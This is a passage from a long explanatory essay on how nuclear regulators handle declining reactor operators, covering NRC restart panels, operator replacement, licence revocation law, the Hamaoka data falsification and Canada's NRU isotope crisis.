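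TEPCO still needed local consent, which Japanese operators seek by custom before a restart. The governor of Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, did not give it until November 2025. TEPCO started Unit 6 in January 2026, stopped it within days, after an alarm in the control-rod equipment, and started it again in February. It could not restart Unit 7 because it had missed an October 2025 deadline for building a backup control facility for use after a terrorist attack. The other five reactors remained shut.

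The first restart came more than two years after the ban ended, so the ban accounts for only part of the plant's long standstill. How much the ban cost TEPCO is hard to say, because the company also lacked local consent in 2021 and might not have been able to run the reactors even without the ban.

### How the NRC decides on a restart

The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) sets out the current rules for the 0350 process, which draw on lessons from Davis-Besse and Fort Calhoun.

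1. **Entry.** The head of the NRC's regional office decides whether to use the process, with the agreement of the director of reactor regulation at headquarters. It is meant especially for a licensee that is still discovering what is wrong. One that already understands its problems may stay under ordinary oversight.
2. **Panel.** The regional head appoints a panel of about nine officials. A senior manager, usually from the region, chairs it, and the plant's senior resident inspector is normally a member. To make decisions, it typically needs the chair or vice chair and three other members, at least one of them from headquarters.
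3. **Restart checklist.** The panel lists the problems that the licensee must resolve before the reactor runs, and the regional head approves the list. A letter or order records what the licensee has to do.
4. **Safety culture.** The licensee needs a third-party assessment, as in Column 4. The panel reviews it and can reuse the NRC's own assessment from a recent 95003 inspection.
5. **Readiness.** Inspectors check that the licensee has completed the items on the list and that the equipment and staff are ready. The panel holds a public meeting near the site.
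6. **Decision.** The panel makes a written recommendation. The regional head decides, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters.
7. **After the restart.** The panel normally stays for another three to six months, and longer if necessary.

The commissioners do not usually vote on whether a plant can restart. They may have to if the plant is shut under their own order, and they did vote on Three Mile Island Unit 1 and Millstone. Leaving the decision to staff is quicker and keeps it with people who know the plant. But the panel normally includes officials who were responsible for overseeing the plant before it shut, and who may have missed the problems they are now asked to judge.

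### What goes on the checklist

The panel can make an issue a condition for restart even if it is unrelated to the original shutdown. The issue can be any White, Yellow or Red result, a licence violation, a failure to keep the plant as designed, or a problem that managers have repeatedly failed to correct. A single White finding is enough, which makes this stricter than the treatment of running reactors.

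The panel can also list anything that leaves the NRC without assurance that the licensee "can or will" operate without undue risk. This standard is almost the same as the Column 5 test, but at a shut plant the NRC can apply it to one part of the organisation, such as maintenance, without declaring the whole licensee unacceptable.

Suppose a reactor shuts down after two emergency pumps fail, and inspectors find that mechanics had skipped steps in their instructions. If the restart checklist requires only pump repairs, the licensee can restart in a few weeks with the same mechanics and habits. A better checklist would also require the licensee to examine other equipment the mechanics had worked on, address the reasons they skipped steps, and demonstrate the new practice on several jobs while inspectors watch. The NRC's rules support this broader checklist because they require the panel to consider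 how far a problem extends and what caused it.

The panel also examines workers' allegations and may review the maintenance backlog. Surveys and interviews about safety culture are less reliable at a shut plant, because people know that the restart depends on the results, and a workforce that has been idle for a year has a strong interest in giving encouraging answers. Behaviour is better evidence than a favourable survey, for example when a technician stops a test because a reading looks odd and managers accept the delay even though it postpones the restart.

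The NRC and the licensee are supposed to agree on the list of restart issues, so it may favour items that are easy to complete, as other negotiated terms do. The panel can let some work wait until after the restart, but it must record why. Outsiders can later use those records to check whether the licensee did the work.

The process also takes inspectors away from other plants. The NRC's review of Davis-Besse, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that the regional branch responsible for it was also overseeing another plant in a long shutdown. Davis-Besse had a good reputation and received little attention while the leak grew worse. The current rules include a warning to managers about diverting inspectors in this way, and about licensees that pay for repairs at a shut plant by cutting spending at their other plants.

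### How a premature release would show

If the NRC let a plant restart too soon, its old weaknesses would probably return under the pressure of normal operation. In the pump example, mechanics might start skipping steps again once managers had a daily production target to meet. The first signs would be the usual small signs of decline, along with missed deadlines for work the panel had let the plant postpone.

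The NRC's usual measures are weak at this stage. Several performance indicators remain invalid after a long shutdown until the plant has produced enough data. The indicator for unplanned scrams is a rate per 7,000 hours of operation, and a plant needs almost ten months of continuous running to accumulate those hours, while the panel may stop monitoring it after three months. The panel is supposed to take this into account and consider extra inspections to make up for the missing data. The panel at Davis-Besse was still monitoring the plant in April 2005, thirteen months after the restart.

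A second long shutdown would be a later and clearer sign that a plant's recovery had been incomplete. Ten of the 41 reactors in Lochbaum's count had two outages of a year or more. In eight of them, the first outage was for accident damage or work on a major component, so the regulator had not been judging whether a failing organisation had recovered. The other two were Davis-Besse, which ran for about 15 years between its long shutdowns, and Sequoyah Unit 1 in Tennessee, which ran for a little over four. A new decline could have begun at Davis-Besse in that time, so Sequoyah is the more plausible case of incomplete recovery, though the dates alone are not enough to confirm it.

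By this measure, plants have rarely been released too early, but the measure is crude. A plant can perform badly for years without a year-long shutdown, as Pilgrim did after 2013. Others closed too soon after restarting to be judged. Rancho Seco, in California, restarted in April 1988 after more than two years offline and closed permanently fourteen months later, when local voters rejected it.

The panel could make an early mistake easier to detect by deciding before the restart which results would lead it to resume special oversight. For example, it might do so if, within two years, two serious failures had a cause marked as resolved on the checklist. The NRC already sets criteria for each plant to leave the process, and criteria for returning to it would make officials less likely to explain away the first signs of a relapse.

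## Replacing the operator or ending the licence

A long shutdown gives a licensee time to repair its plant and its management. If the regulator still doesn't trust the licensee after that, either another operator must take over the plant or the permission to run it must end.

### New managers under the same licence

The simplest change is to bring in another company's managers without transferring the licence. Omaha Public Power District, a publicly owned utility, did this at Fort Calhoun, its only reactor. The plant shut down for refuelling in April 2011. In June the Missouri River flooded the land around it and a fire broke out in its electrical equipment, and by the end of the year the NRC had put it under the 0350 process. In August 2012 the utility signed a 20-year agreement for Exelon to run the plant day to day, while the utility remained the owner and licensee.

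A utility with one reactor has few experienced managers, while Exelon could send people and procedures from a large fleet. The NRC approved a restart in December 2013, sixteen months after the agreement. In October 2016 the utility closed the plant permanently because it could get electricity more cheaply elsewhere. The restart is some evidence that the new management worked, but the NRC's restart checklist would have put pressure on any manager.

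Clinton, in Illinois, took longer to recover. Its owner, Illinois Power, also had only one reactor, which stopped in September 1996 and stayed shut for more than two years. In 1998 Illinois Power hired managers from PECO Energy, the renamed company whose operators had slept in the control room at Peach Bottom. The reactor restarted in 1999, a joint venture half owned by PECO bought it that December, and it was still running 25 years later. PECO was able to help another company's plant recover eleven years after the NRC had shut down Peach Bottom. If the NRC had revoked PECO's licences instead, the industry might have lost a competent operator.

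The British government has changed who controls a licensee without replacing the licensee. From 2008, a private consortium owned Sellafield Ltd, which holds the Sellafield site licence. After criticism of delays and rising costs, the government's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority ended the arrangement and took over the company in April 2016. Sellafield Ltd kept its licence and most of its staff. The decision belonged to the authority as the site's owner, not to ONR.

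### Monju

Replacing an operator requires a willing replacement, and Japan could not find one for Monju, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor meant to produce more fuel than it consumed. Monju first ran in 1994, leaked sodium in 1995, and then ran only briefly in 2010. In 2012 its operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, turned out to have missed inspections of nearly 10,000 pieces of equipment. In May 2013 the Nuclear Regulation Authority barred the agency from preparing to restart the reactor, but inspectors kept finding faults in its maintenance.

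In November 2015 the authority advised the science minister, who supervised the agency, to find within about six months another organisation to run Monju. If the minister could not, the authority said, the government should rethink the whole project. The recommendation was not binding, but the minister could hardly ignore it because the authority also controlled whether Monju could restart.

Few organisations had experience with sodium-cooled reactors, and Japan's electricity companies did not want to run this one. The government also estimated that a restart would take about eight years and cost at least 540 billion yen. In December 2016 it decided to close the reactor. Cost and the difficulty of finding an operator both contributed to the closure, and a cheaper, more conventional plant might have found one.

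The Japan Atomic Energy Agency is now dismantling the Monju reactor, which should take about 30 years. The regulator had judged the agency unfit to operate the reactor, but nobody else was available to remove the sodium and the fuel.

### Transferring a licence

A licence transfer replaces the licensee itself. Section 184 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC's written consent for any transfer, including the sale of a company that controls a licensee. The NRC examines whether the buyer has competent staff and enough money, including for decommissioning. It can refuse or attach conditions, but it can't choose the buyer or set the price. A transfer therefore depends on a willing seller and buyer.

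That makes transfer a poor emergency measure, although it can work well when both sides expect to profit. Dominion bought Millstone almost three years after the first of the plant's reactors had restarted, so it did not have to rescue a shut plant. Owners can also sell closed plants. In 2019 Entergy sold Pilgrim to Holtec, which dismantles reactors and takes over their decommissioning funds.

A British site licence cannot be transferred, so the new operator has to apply for its own, and ONR examines it as it would any other applicant.

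Ontario changed the operator of its Bruce nuclear site by leasing it out. By 1998 Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity company, had shut all four reactors at the site's Bruce A station, mostly to concentrate its staff on better-performing reactors. In 2001 its successor leased the site to Bruce Power, a new company led by British Energy. The regulator had approved Bruce Power, which was a competent operator, but within eighteen months British Energy ran out of money. It nearly went bankrupt in 2002 and sold its share the following year. Bruce Power continued under new owners and eventually returned all four reactors to service, the last of them in 2012.

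### Short terms and refusals

A regulator that sets the length of a licence can shorten it as a warning. Canada's regulator did this in December 1996, when it renewed the Pickering station's licence for six months instead of the two years usual at the time. A short renewal brings the licensee back to a public hearing, where it has to justify keeping the licence. The regulator does not have to prove that the licensee should lose it.

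A short licence also means more hearings for the regulator's staff, and it becomes less of a threat if each one leads to another. In August 1997 Ontario Hydro published a very critical review of its own nuclear business and announced that it would shut its seven oldest working reactors, including Pickering's first four. The short licence may have added to the pressure, but the company's review was the more direct cause.

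Canadian licence terms have since become much longer. The regulator renewed the Darlington station's licence in 2025 for 20 years, so it will not have another routine chance to shorten the term until about 2045. It can still amend or suspend the licence before then.

Refusing to renew a licence is a stronger measure. In January 2007 the Canadian regulator declined to renew the processing licence of SRB Technologies, an Ontario maker of signs lit by tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that had contaminated groundwater at the site. The company could keep its material but not process it until it regained permission in 2008. No Canadian power reactor is known to have been refused a licence renewal for poor safety performance.

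In the United States, if a licensee applies for renewal in time, federal law keeps the old licence in force until the NRC decides, so a delayed decision cannot by itself end the licence.

Refusing a licence is easier before a plant has started operating. In January 1984 a panel of NRC judges refused Commonwealth Edison a licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, because they lacked confidence in the quality of the contractors' work. An appeal board ordered a further hearing, the company re-examined the work, and Byron received its licence before the end of the year.

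In November 2024, Japan's nuclear regulator refused to let Japan Atomic Power Company restart Tsuruga Unit 2 because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was the first refusal under the standards adopted after Fukushima. The company had also rewritten geological records during the review, but the refusal was not based on its conduct. The company kept its underlying permit and said it would apply again.

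### Hamaoka

The applicant's conduct was the central issue at Hamaoka, Chubu Electric Power's only nuclear plant. The plant stands on the Pacific coast where Japan expects a very large earthquake, and its reactors have been idle since the government asked Chubu to stop them in 2011. Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 for the reviews it needed to restart Units 3 and 4.

The reviews depended on an estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might have to survive. Chubu told the regulator that it had generated 20 simulated earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. In fact, its employees first chose the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Suppose that most simulated waves have a strength of about 1,000 and a minority fall below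 900. An employee who wants a low result picks a wave of 800 and adds 19 others between 700 and 900. The chosen wave is close to the average of the 20, so a reviewer who sees only that set cannot detect the manipulation.

NEI Magazine reports that Chubu asked a contractor to select from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. The regulator broadly accepted the resulting estimate in 2023.

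The falsification had begun by about 2012, and senior managers dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The regulator learned of it only in February 2025, from a tip-off, and began questioning Chubu that May. Its staff later found that, after the questioning began, Chubu rewrote data behind 69 of the 225 suspect assessments.

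Chubu made the problem public on 5 January 2026. Two days later the regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the review would probably go "back to square one", according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026). The regulator first took the milder step of pausing the review on 14 January, as The Star's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* (2026) reports. Its order of the same day, Nuclear Regulation Authority's *核原料物質、核燃料物質及び原子炉の規制に関する法律第６７条第１項の規定に基づく報告の徴収について* (2026), gave Chubu until 31 March to report the facts, with the causes, the outside investigators' findings and the remedies to follow as soon as they were ready. On 26 January inspectors entered the company's headquarters to examine records and interview staff, according to The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over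 data fraud* (2026).

By July Yamanaka suspected a cover-up with "malicious intent", but the regulator had not decided on its formal response. In September a committee of outside lawyers confirmed false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of the 225 assessments. On 14 September, before the regulator had decided, Chubu chose to withdraw both applications and announced that its president and chairman would resign. It filed the withdrawal later that month, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*.

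On 30 October the industry ministry, which regulates Chubu as an electricity company, separately announced that a business improvement order was necessary and gave the company until 12 November to respond, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産省、中部電力に業務改善命令へ 浜岡原発の地震動評価の不正で弁明の機会 期限は11月12日* (2026). Chubu submitted an improvement plan to the minister on 26 November. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company also announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. It asked one of them, a retired president, to voluntarily give up half of six months' pay.

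The nuclear regulator had not yet issued its penalty at the start of December. Its staff had reportedly rated the case at the most serious of four levels, and Japanese media expected a decision before the end of the year, according to *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, a Chinese news report by 张 (2026).

In eleven months the regulator had investigated, paused the review and demanded explanations, but it had not refused the applications or revoked any permit. Chubu had applied to change its existing permits, so those permits stayed in place when it withdrew the applications. Japan's reactor law allows the regulator to revoke a permit or suspend a reactor's operation for up to a year if the operator breaks the rules. A year's suspension would have little effect on reactors that have not run since 2011. Chubu has already lost more by withdrawing, because any new application would need new earthquake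 data, and the regulator would have good reason to check all of it.

### The grounds for revocation in US law

Under Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC "may" revoke a licence on any of several grounds, so it is never obliged to. The examples in this table are invented.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| A material false statement in the application | The company claims to have tested an emergency pump that it never tested. |
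| Conditions that would have justified refusing the original licence | Inspectors find that the company no longer has enough qualified engineers to run the plant. |
| Failure to build or operate the plant as the licence requires | Managers run the reactor for weeks with one of two required cooling systems out of service. |
| Violation of the Act or of an NRC regulation | Supervisors punish a technician for reporting a cracked pipe. |

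The second ground best fits a declining operator. Under the U.S. Code, it allows the NRC to consider whether it would license the company today, using evidence from any report or inspection. The fourth is so broad that most plants have probably met it at some time, since it covers even minor violations. The NRC had legal grounds to begin revocation at Davis-Besse, Millstone and Peach Bottom.

### Notice and a second chance

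Section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which applies to federal licences in general, requires the NRC to tell a licensee in writing which facts or conduct may justify revocation before it begins revocation proceedings. The NRC must then give the licensee a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying.

This second chance helps a licensee in decline. Suppose the NRC warns a company that it may lose its licence for neglecting 60 safety valves. If the company repairs the valves and can show that it now meets every requirement, the NRC no longer has a case based on the valves, even if the habits that led to the neglect are unchanged. The NRC would need separate evidence about the organisation, such as a record of similar failures after similar promises.

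By law, the agency can skip the warning and the second chance only if the licensee acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A company that lied about its inspections could meet the first condition, and a plant in immediate danger could meet the second. An operator that has simply become slow and careless may meet neither, at least until the danger is serious.

If the NRC moves to revoke the licence, the licensee can demand a hearing and appeal, as it can against other orders, and NRC staff must prove their case before the agency's judges. The Three Mile Island hearing, which concerned only a restart, took years, so a contested revocation could easily last as long. The NRC can order the reactor to stay shut during that time.

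### Taking back the fuel and taking over the plant

Once it has revoked a licence, the NRC may immediately retake the licensee's "special nuclear material" (plutonium and enriched uranium). Congress wrote this power into law in 1954, when the federal government owned all such material and companies only used it. Private ownership became legal in 1964. Today a large plant may hold hundreds of tonnes of spent fuel, and the government has no repository for it, so retaking it would probably mean guarding it on site.

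In a case of extreme importance to national security or public safety, the NRC can take the nuclear material, or enter the plant and operate it, before completing the usual procedures. It must pay compensation for using the plant.

Section 188 lets the NRC have the government take over a plant after its licence is revoked. The NRC must first find that "public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running, and consult the state or federal agency that regulates the plant's electricity business. The takeover can last until a new licence takes effect. The NRC can also use this power if the government's own "production program" needs the plant, a phrase from the years when the agency that licensed reactors also made plutonium for weapons.

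Section 188 has no known uses. It applies only after the NRC has revoked a plant's licence under section 186, which has never happened to an operating power reactor.

Section 188 would be difficult to use. The NRC employs inspectors, and the people qualified to operate a particular reactor mostly work for its owner, because an operator's personal licence covers only a named plant. The government would have to keep the existing crews and replace the managers above them, perhaps with managers from another utility or from the Tennessee Valley Authority. Omaha Public Power District did roughly this at Fort Calhoun by contract, without a revocation. Section 188 would matter most if an owner refused to cooperate or had collapsed.

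The government has taken over one licensed nuclear site by another route. At West Valley, in New York, a private company reprocessed spent fuel until 1972 and later decided to quit the business, leaving about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste in tanks. Congress passed a special law in 1980, and the Department of Energy took possession of the plant in 1982 to solidify the waste. The state of New York, which owned the site, kept the NRC licence, but the NRC suspended its technical requirements while the department was in charge. The takeover needed a new statute and concerned waste rather than electricity, so it is only a loose guide to how section 188 might work.

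### Revocation in Britain

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 allows ONR to revoke a site licence at any time, and British law does not list grounds for doing so. ONR would not need to prove a particular kind of violation, but it would still have to act reasonably and fairly, since the licensee could ask a court to review the decision.

The broader power doesn't make it easier for an operator to leave the site, because the former licensee's period of responsibility continues after a revocation. During that period it must maintain warning notices on the site. The period can end before the site is free of danger only if ONR grants a new licence for the site, so ONR would have to find a successor to relieve the old operator of its duties any sooner.

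Britain has no close equivalent to section 188. A 2022 law allows a court to appoint a special administrator to keep construction or generation going at some new nuclear projects if the company becomes insolvent. The law does not cover a solvent operator with poor safety performance.

### The record

No regulator is known to have revoked a power reactor's operating licence because the licensee's safety performance had declined. Several cases come near it:

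| Case | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Point Unit 1, New York, 1980 | The NRC withdrew the owner's authority to operate. The owner kept the licence to possess the plant. | The emergency cooling system did not meet requirements, and the reactor had been shut since 1974. |
| Mülheim-Kärlich, Germany, 1988 | A federal court annulled a construction permit, and the reactor never ran again. | The authorities had not properly assessed a change in the building's position. |
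| Vandellós I, Spain, 1990 | The government permanently withdrew permission to operate. | A serious fire in 1989, after which the owner did not want to pay for the safety improvements the regulator required. |
| Barsebäck Unit 1, Sweden, 1999 | The government ended the right to operate, and the owner received compensation. | Energy policy |
| JCO, Japan, 2000 | The government revoked a fuel company's licence. | A fatal accident caused by illegal working methods |

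Vandellós I is the closest example of a power reactor losing its licence. The Spanish government withdrew permission to operate for safety reasons, but an accident had already stopped the reactor, and the owner had little wish to repair it.

JCO, which made nuclear fuel but generated no electricity, is the clearest case of a company losing its nuclear licence through bad practice. Workers at its factory in Tokaimura had for years used steel buckets to mix uranium solutions, in breach of the approved method. On 30 September 1999 they poured too much into one tank and set off a chain reaction. Two of them died of radiation exposure. The government revoked the licence only after this fatal accident, in March 2000. JCO never processed uranium again, but the company survived and remained responsible for the radioactive waste at the site.

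The negative finding is firmest for the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and western Europe, where regulators publish their major decisions and journalists cover them. It is weaker for Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which disclose less, particularly in English. The IAEA's database lists the world's reactors and their closure dates, but not how each licence ended. An obscure revocation could have been overlooked, though one that closed a large working plant would be hard to miss.

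### The licences that the NRC does revoke

The NRC has revoked licences of a much smaller kind, held by companies, hospitals and laboratories that use radioactive material. In 1992, its judges upheld the revocation of a licence held by Piping Specialists, a Missouri company that used radioactive sources to photograph the inside of welds. Other such licensees have lost their licences just for not paying their fees.

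The legal grounds and the right to a hearing are essentially the same as for a reactor, but there is far less physical work. A typical weld-inspection firm owns a few radioactive sources, each in a shielded container that one person can carry. They need no pumps, cooling water or overnight staff. The NRC can order the firm to lock them up and transfer them to the manufacturer or another licensee. Once it has checked that they have arrived, it can close the case. The firm's customers can hire a competitor the next week.

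## Whether a licence can become too consequential to withdraw

A region cannot replace a large reactor as easily as a factory can replace a weld-inspection firm. Perhaps regulators never revoke a power reactor's licence for declining safety because society cannot spare the reactor, and its operator knows this.

### The argument in steps

1. Withdrawing the licence of an important plant would cost society a great deal.
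2. The regulator knows this and gives it enough weight that it will not withdraw the licence.
3. The operator knows that the regulator will not.
4. The threat of withdrawal therefore has little effect on how the operator behaves.
5. Safety declines, and the regulator tolerates it.

The same worry exists in other industries. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) describes banks and drug companies as too big to fail and perhaps "too big to nail". In this account, Pfizer negotiated three successive integrity agreements with US prosecutors as new offences came to light, and governments wanted it to survive because it held patents on life-saving drugs. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors indicted it over its work for Enron. US prosecutors made 18 agreements to defer or drop a corporate prosecution in the ten years before that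 collapse, and 419 from 2002 to 2016.

The steps can fail separately. A regulator might ignore the cost of closing a plant, for example, or an operator might fear a long shutdown so much that it hardly matters whether the threat of revocation is credible.

### What society loses when a reactor stops

Take a reactor of 1,000 megawatts (MW) running at full power, and assume that its electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

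| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Output per day | 24,000 MWh |
| Lost sales per day | $1.2 million |
| Maximum NRC civil penalty, per violation per day | $372,240 |
| Running time needed to earn that penalty | About 7.5 hours |

The owner bears the lost sales, but society usually loses less, because other power stations make up the output and consumers pay only the difference in cost. If the replacement costs $10 per MWh more than running the reactor, society loses $240,000 a day, plus the harm from any extra pollution. The average US reactor supplies only about 0.2% of the country's electricity, although the town next to it may depend on it for jobs and taxes.

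The loss is much greater when many reactors stop together. In late August 2022, 32 of France's 56 reactors were out of service, about a dozen because of corrosion problems in their pipework, while European electricity prices were at record levels. France's nuclear regulator had warned for years that the country needed enough spare capacity to let several reactors stop at once. Without it, decisions about safety would also have to take the electricity supply into account.

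So the first step of the argument holds for a fleet with a shared fault or for a plant nobody can replace. It is much weaker for a single reactor on a large grid.

### Whether regulators give that loss any weight

A US federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding how much safety is adequate, only when deciding on improvements beyond that level. US law therefore partly forbids what the second step describes, although an official might still think about cost in private. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's costs clearly affected the date of the shutdown, but nobody proved that NRC staff put them ahead of safety.

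Critics from the other side complain that the NRC gives too little weight to a reactor's value. In 2022 the commissioners cut about 20 years from the renewed licences of the Peach Bottom and Turkey Point plants because of a legal flaw in the environmental review. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, objected in *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* that no other federal safety regulator ignores the social benefits of what it regulates. It also feared that early closures would increase carbon emissions. But the licences still ran until the early 2030s and the NRC could restore the lost years after a new review, so the decision is weak evidence that it would close a working plant.

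Congress has since moved towards the institute's view. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to adopt a mission statement that commits it to regulating without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. This makes the benefits of a running reactor an official concern of the agency, though the rule on adequate protection remains in force.

### What revocation adds once the reactor is shut

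A rival explanation for the lack of revocations is that regulators recognise that revocation, their strongest legal power, is a poor tool. A regulator that has lost confidence in an operator can stop the reactor first, which removes most of the danger. Revoking the licence then adds little safety, and it leaves the same organisation looking after the fuel with less income and less reason for good staff to stay.

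If the reactor would have stayed shut anyway, revoking its licence prevents no reactor accident. Revocation can help only by preventing a restart that the regulator would wrongly have allowed. The next table illustrates this with invented but plausible numbers. The accident cost is somewhat higher than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima.

| | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoided by revocation | A 1 in 10 chance of a mistaken restart, which adds 5 in 100,000 a year to core damage frequency for two years before the regulator notices | 1 in 100,000 |
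| Value of avoiding it | An accident costs $200 billion | $2 million |
| Cost of revocation | A 9 in 10 chance that the reactor would have run safely for 20 more years, with replacement electricity at $10 per MWh extra | About $1.6 billion |

The cost is about 800 times the benefit. The risk figures could easily be wrong, since the NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse left out the corrosion that proved most dangerous. But even if the chance of a mistaken restart were 5 in 10 and the added risk were 20 times higher, the benefit would be only $200 million, against a cost of about $880 million. Discounting future years would narrow the gap but not close it.

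By the same arithmetic, suspending a reactor can cost more than the risk it removes. An added risk of 5 in 100,000 a year, multiplied by $200 billion, comes to $10 million a year, while replacing the reactor's output costs about $88 million. A regulator that followed these numbers would leave the reactor running until the added risk reached about 1 in 2,300 a year, which is well into the NRC's Red band. Regulators have stopped reactors over much smaller risks, and they stopped Peach Bottom with no calculated risk at all. Either they don't accept this kind of calculation or they distrust the numbers that go into it, and both possibilities count against the second step of the argument.

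Closed reactors help distinguish the two explanations. If the NRC were reluctant to revoke licences because of the lost output, it should find revocation easy for a reactor that will never run again. Yet it kept the licences for Millstone Unit 1 and the wrecked Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in force, without the right to operate, because somebody had to remain answerable for what was left, as the rival explanation predicts. The revoked licences of weld-inspection firms don't help decide the matter, because the firms' work is easy to replace and their radioactive sources are easy to remove.

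### Canada's NRU reactor

The argument fits one research reactor, the National Research Universal (NRU) at Chalk River, Ontario, better than any power plant. The federally owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) operated NRU, which started in 1957. Its products included molybdenum-99, which decays into the isotope hospitals use most often for scans. The natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources (2008) that NRU supplied more than half of the world's medical isotopes, used in 25,000 procedures a day.

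Nobody can stockpile molybdenum-99. Half of it decays every 66 hours, so after a week only about 17% remains.

AECL had meant to retire NRU by 2005 and replace it with two new reactors, called MAPLE, but serious defects kept them from producing anything. The old reactor therefore needed safety upgrades, including an emergency power supply built to survive an earthquake. In December 2005 AECL wrote to the regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, that the upgrades were fully operational. But it had not connected the new supply to two of the main cooling pumps. AECL later maintained that its correspondence had always made this clear and that its licence did not require the connection, but the regulator disagreed.

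| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2007 | NRU stops for routine maintenance. |
| 22 November | AECL notifies the government that it is extending the shutdown. |
| 7 December | AECL asks to restart with one of the two pumps connected. |
| 8 December | The regulator's president, Linda Keen, tells Lunn that AECL's safety case is deficient. |
| 11 December | The government directs the regulator to take patients' health into account, and introduces an emergency bill. |
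| 16 December | NRU returns to high power with one pump connected. |
| 15 January 2008 | The government removes Keen as president. |
| 1 February | AECL finishes connecting the second pump. |

AECL extended the shutdown voluntarily, but Keen said at a public hearing on 6 December that the commission would otherwise have ordered one.

The shortage soon affected patients. Karen Gulenchyn, who ran nuclear medicine at two hospital groups in Hamilton, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources (2008) in February that she and other medical advisers had estimated the effects of postponing scans. About 10% of the postponements could lead to serious harm and another 50% to delayed treatment or unnecessary suffering, while the remaining 40% would be safe. Hospitals coped by sharing supplies and rebooking patients, but the advisers thought the shortage would have become unmanageable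 within a week of Parliament's vote.

The government pushed the bill through the House of Commons in a single evening, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. All parties supported it. The law allowed AECL to run the reactor for up to 120 days despite any licence conditions about the pumps. Keen objected that this let a government-owned company regulate itself, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory bypass* reported.

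The two sides were partly answering different questions about safety. Lunn's outside experts compared the reactor with its own past and concluded that, with one pump connected, it would be safer than ever. One of the regulator's directors agreed that it would be safer than before. Keen compared it with the standard a reactor should meet, and put the chance of fuel failure without the connections at 1 in 1,000, against an international standard of 1 in 1,000,000. AECL (2008) replied that no such international standard for fuel failure existed. The experts' conclusion didn't establish whether Keen was right to insist, because an old reactor can be safer than it was last year and still fall short of its licence.

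Lunn accused Keen of not bringing the case to a hearing urgently enough. Keen answered that AECL had never submitted a complete safety case for the commission to hear. World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator* reports that Keen remained an ordinary member of the commission after her dismissal as president. In 2009 the Federal Court upheld the dismissal on the ground that presidents held that office at the government's pleasure. Gordon Edwards, an anti-nuclear campaigner, pointed out to the committee that the regulator reported to Parliament through the minister responsible for AECL. The minister therefore had a conflict of interest whenever AECL and the regulator disagreed.

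Keen understood the consequences of the shutdown and still did not give way, so the second step of the argument fails in this case. The government and Parliament did give way, and they had the power to override the regulator. It is harder to say whether AECL had relied on being irreplaceable. AECL went two years without connecting the pumps and had not bought all the necessary equipment. But it was also short of money, and Lunn himself said that governments had neglected it for up to 15 years.

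### The leak of 2009

In May 2009, AECL found heavy water leaking from NRU's reactor vessel, which had corroded. The reactor was shut down for 15 months, about sixteen times as long as in 2007. This time Parliament could not help, because the vessel needed physical repair. AECL repaired it, the regulator approved a restart, and isotope production resumed in August 2010.

For part of that time a large Dutch isotope reactor was also shut for repairs. Hospitals switched to other isotopes where they could, other reactors produced more, and a Polish reactor joined the market. The world had more room to adapt than the 2007 crisis suggested, but many patients still waited longer for scans or received less suitable ones.

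NRU had become so important partly because low isotope prices gave few others a reason to build spare capacity. A witness at a later hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources said Canada supplied isotopes below cost and so subsidised nuclear medicine around the world. Governments could have reduced the regulator's dilemma years earlier by paying for spare capacity. AECL abandoned the MAPLE reactors in May 2008, and NRU closed for good in 2018.

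The United States has recently seen related pressure. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, judges that the agency's membership, mandate and relationship with the executive changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period of the previous four decades. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a campaign group, quotes former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane as warning that a regulator is no longer independent once the White House takes part in its decisions. No order to keep an unsafe reactor running is known to have followed, but a commissioner who votes to close an important plant now has more reason to expect dismissal.

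### Germany's closures by statute

Germany ended the operating rights of far larger plants. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, the federal government had the seven oldest reactors shut down for three months. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. In August a new law permanently ended the right of all eight to produce electricity and set closing dates for the other nine, the latest at the end of 2022. The eight had a combined capacity of about 8,400 MW, and nuclear power had supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010.

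The government acted because it no longer accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power, not because the operators had performed poorly. An official safety review in the spring of 2011 had found no reason to close the plants immediately. The companies kept their licensing duties for the closed plants and had to dismantle them.

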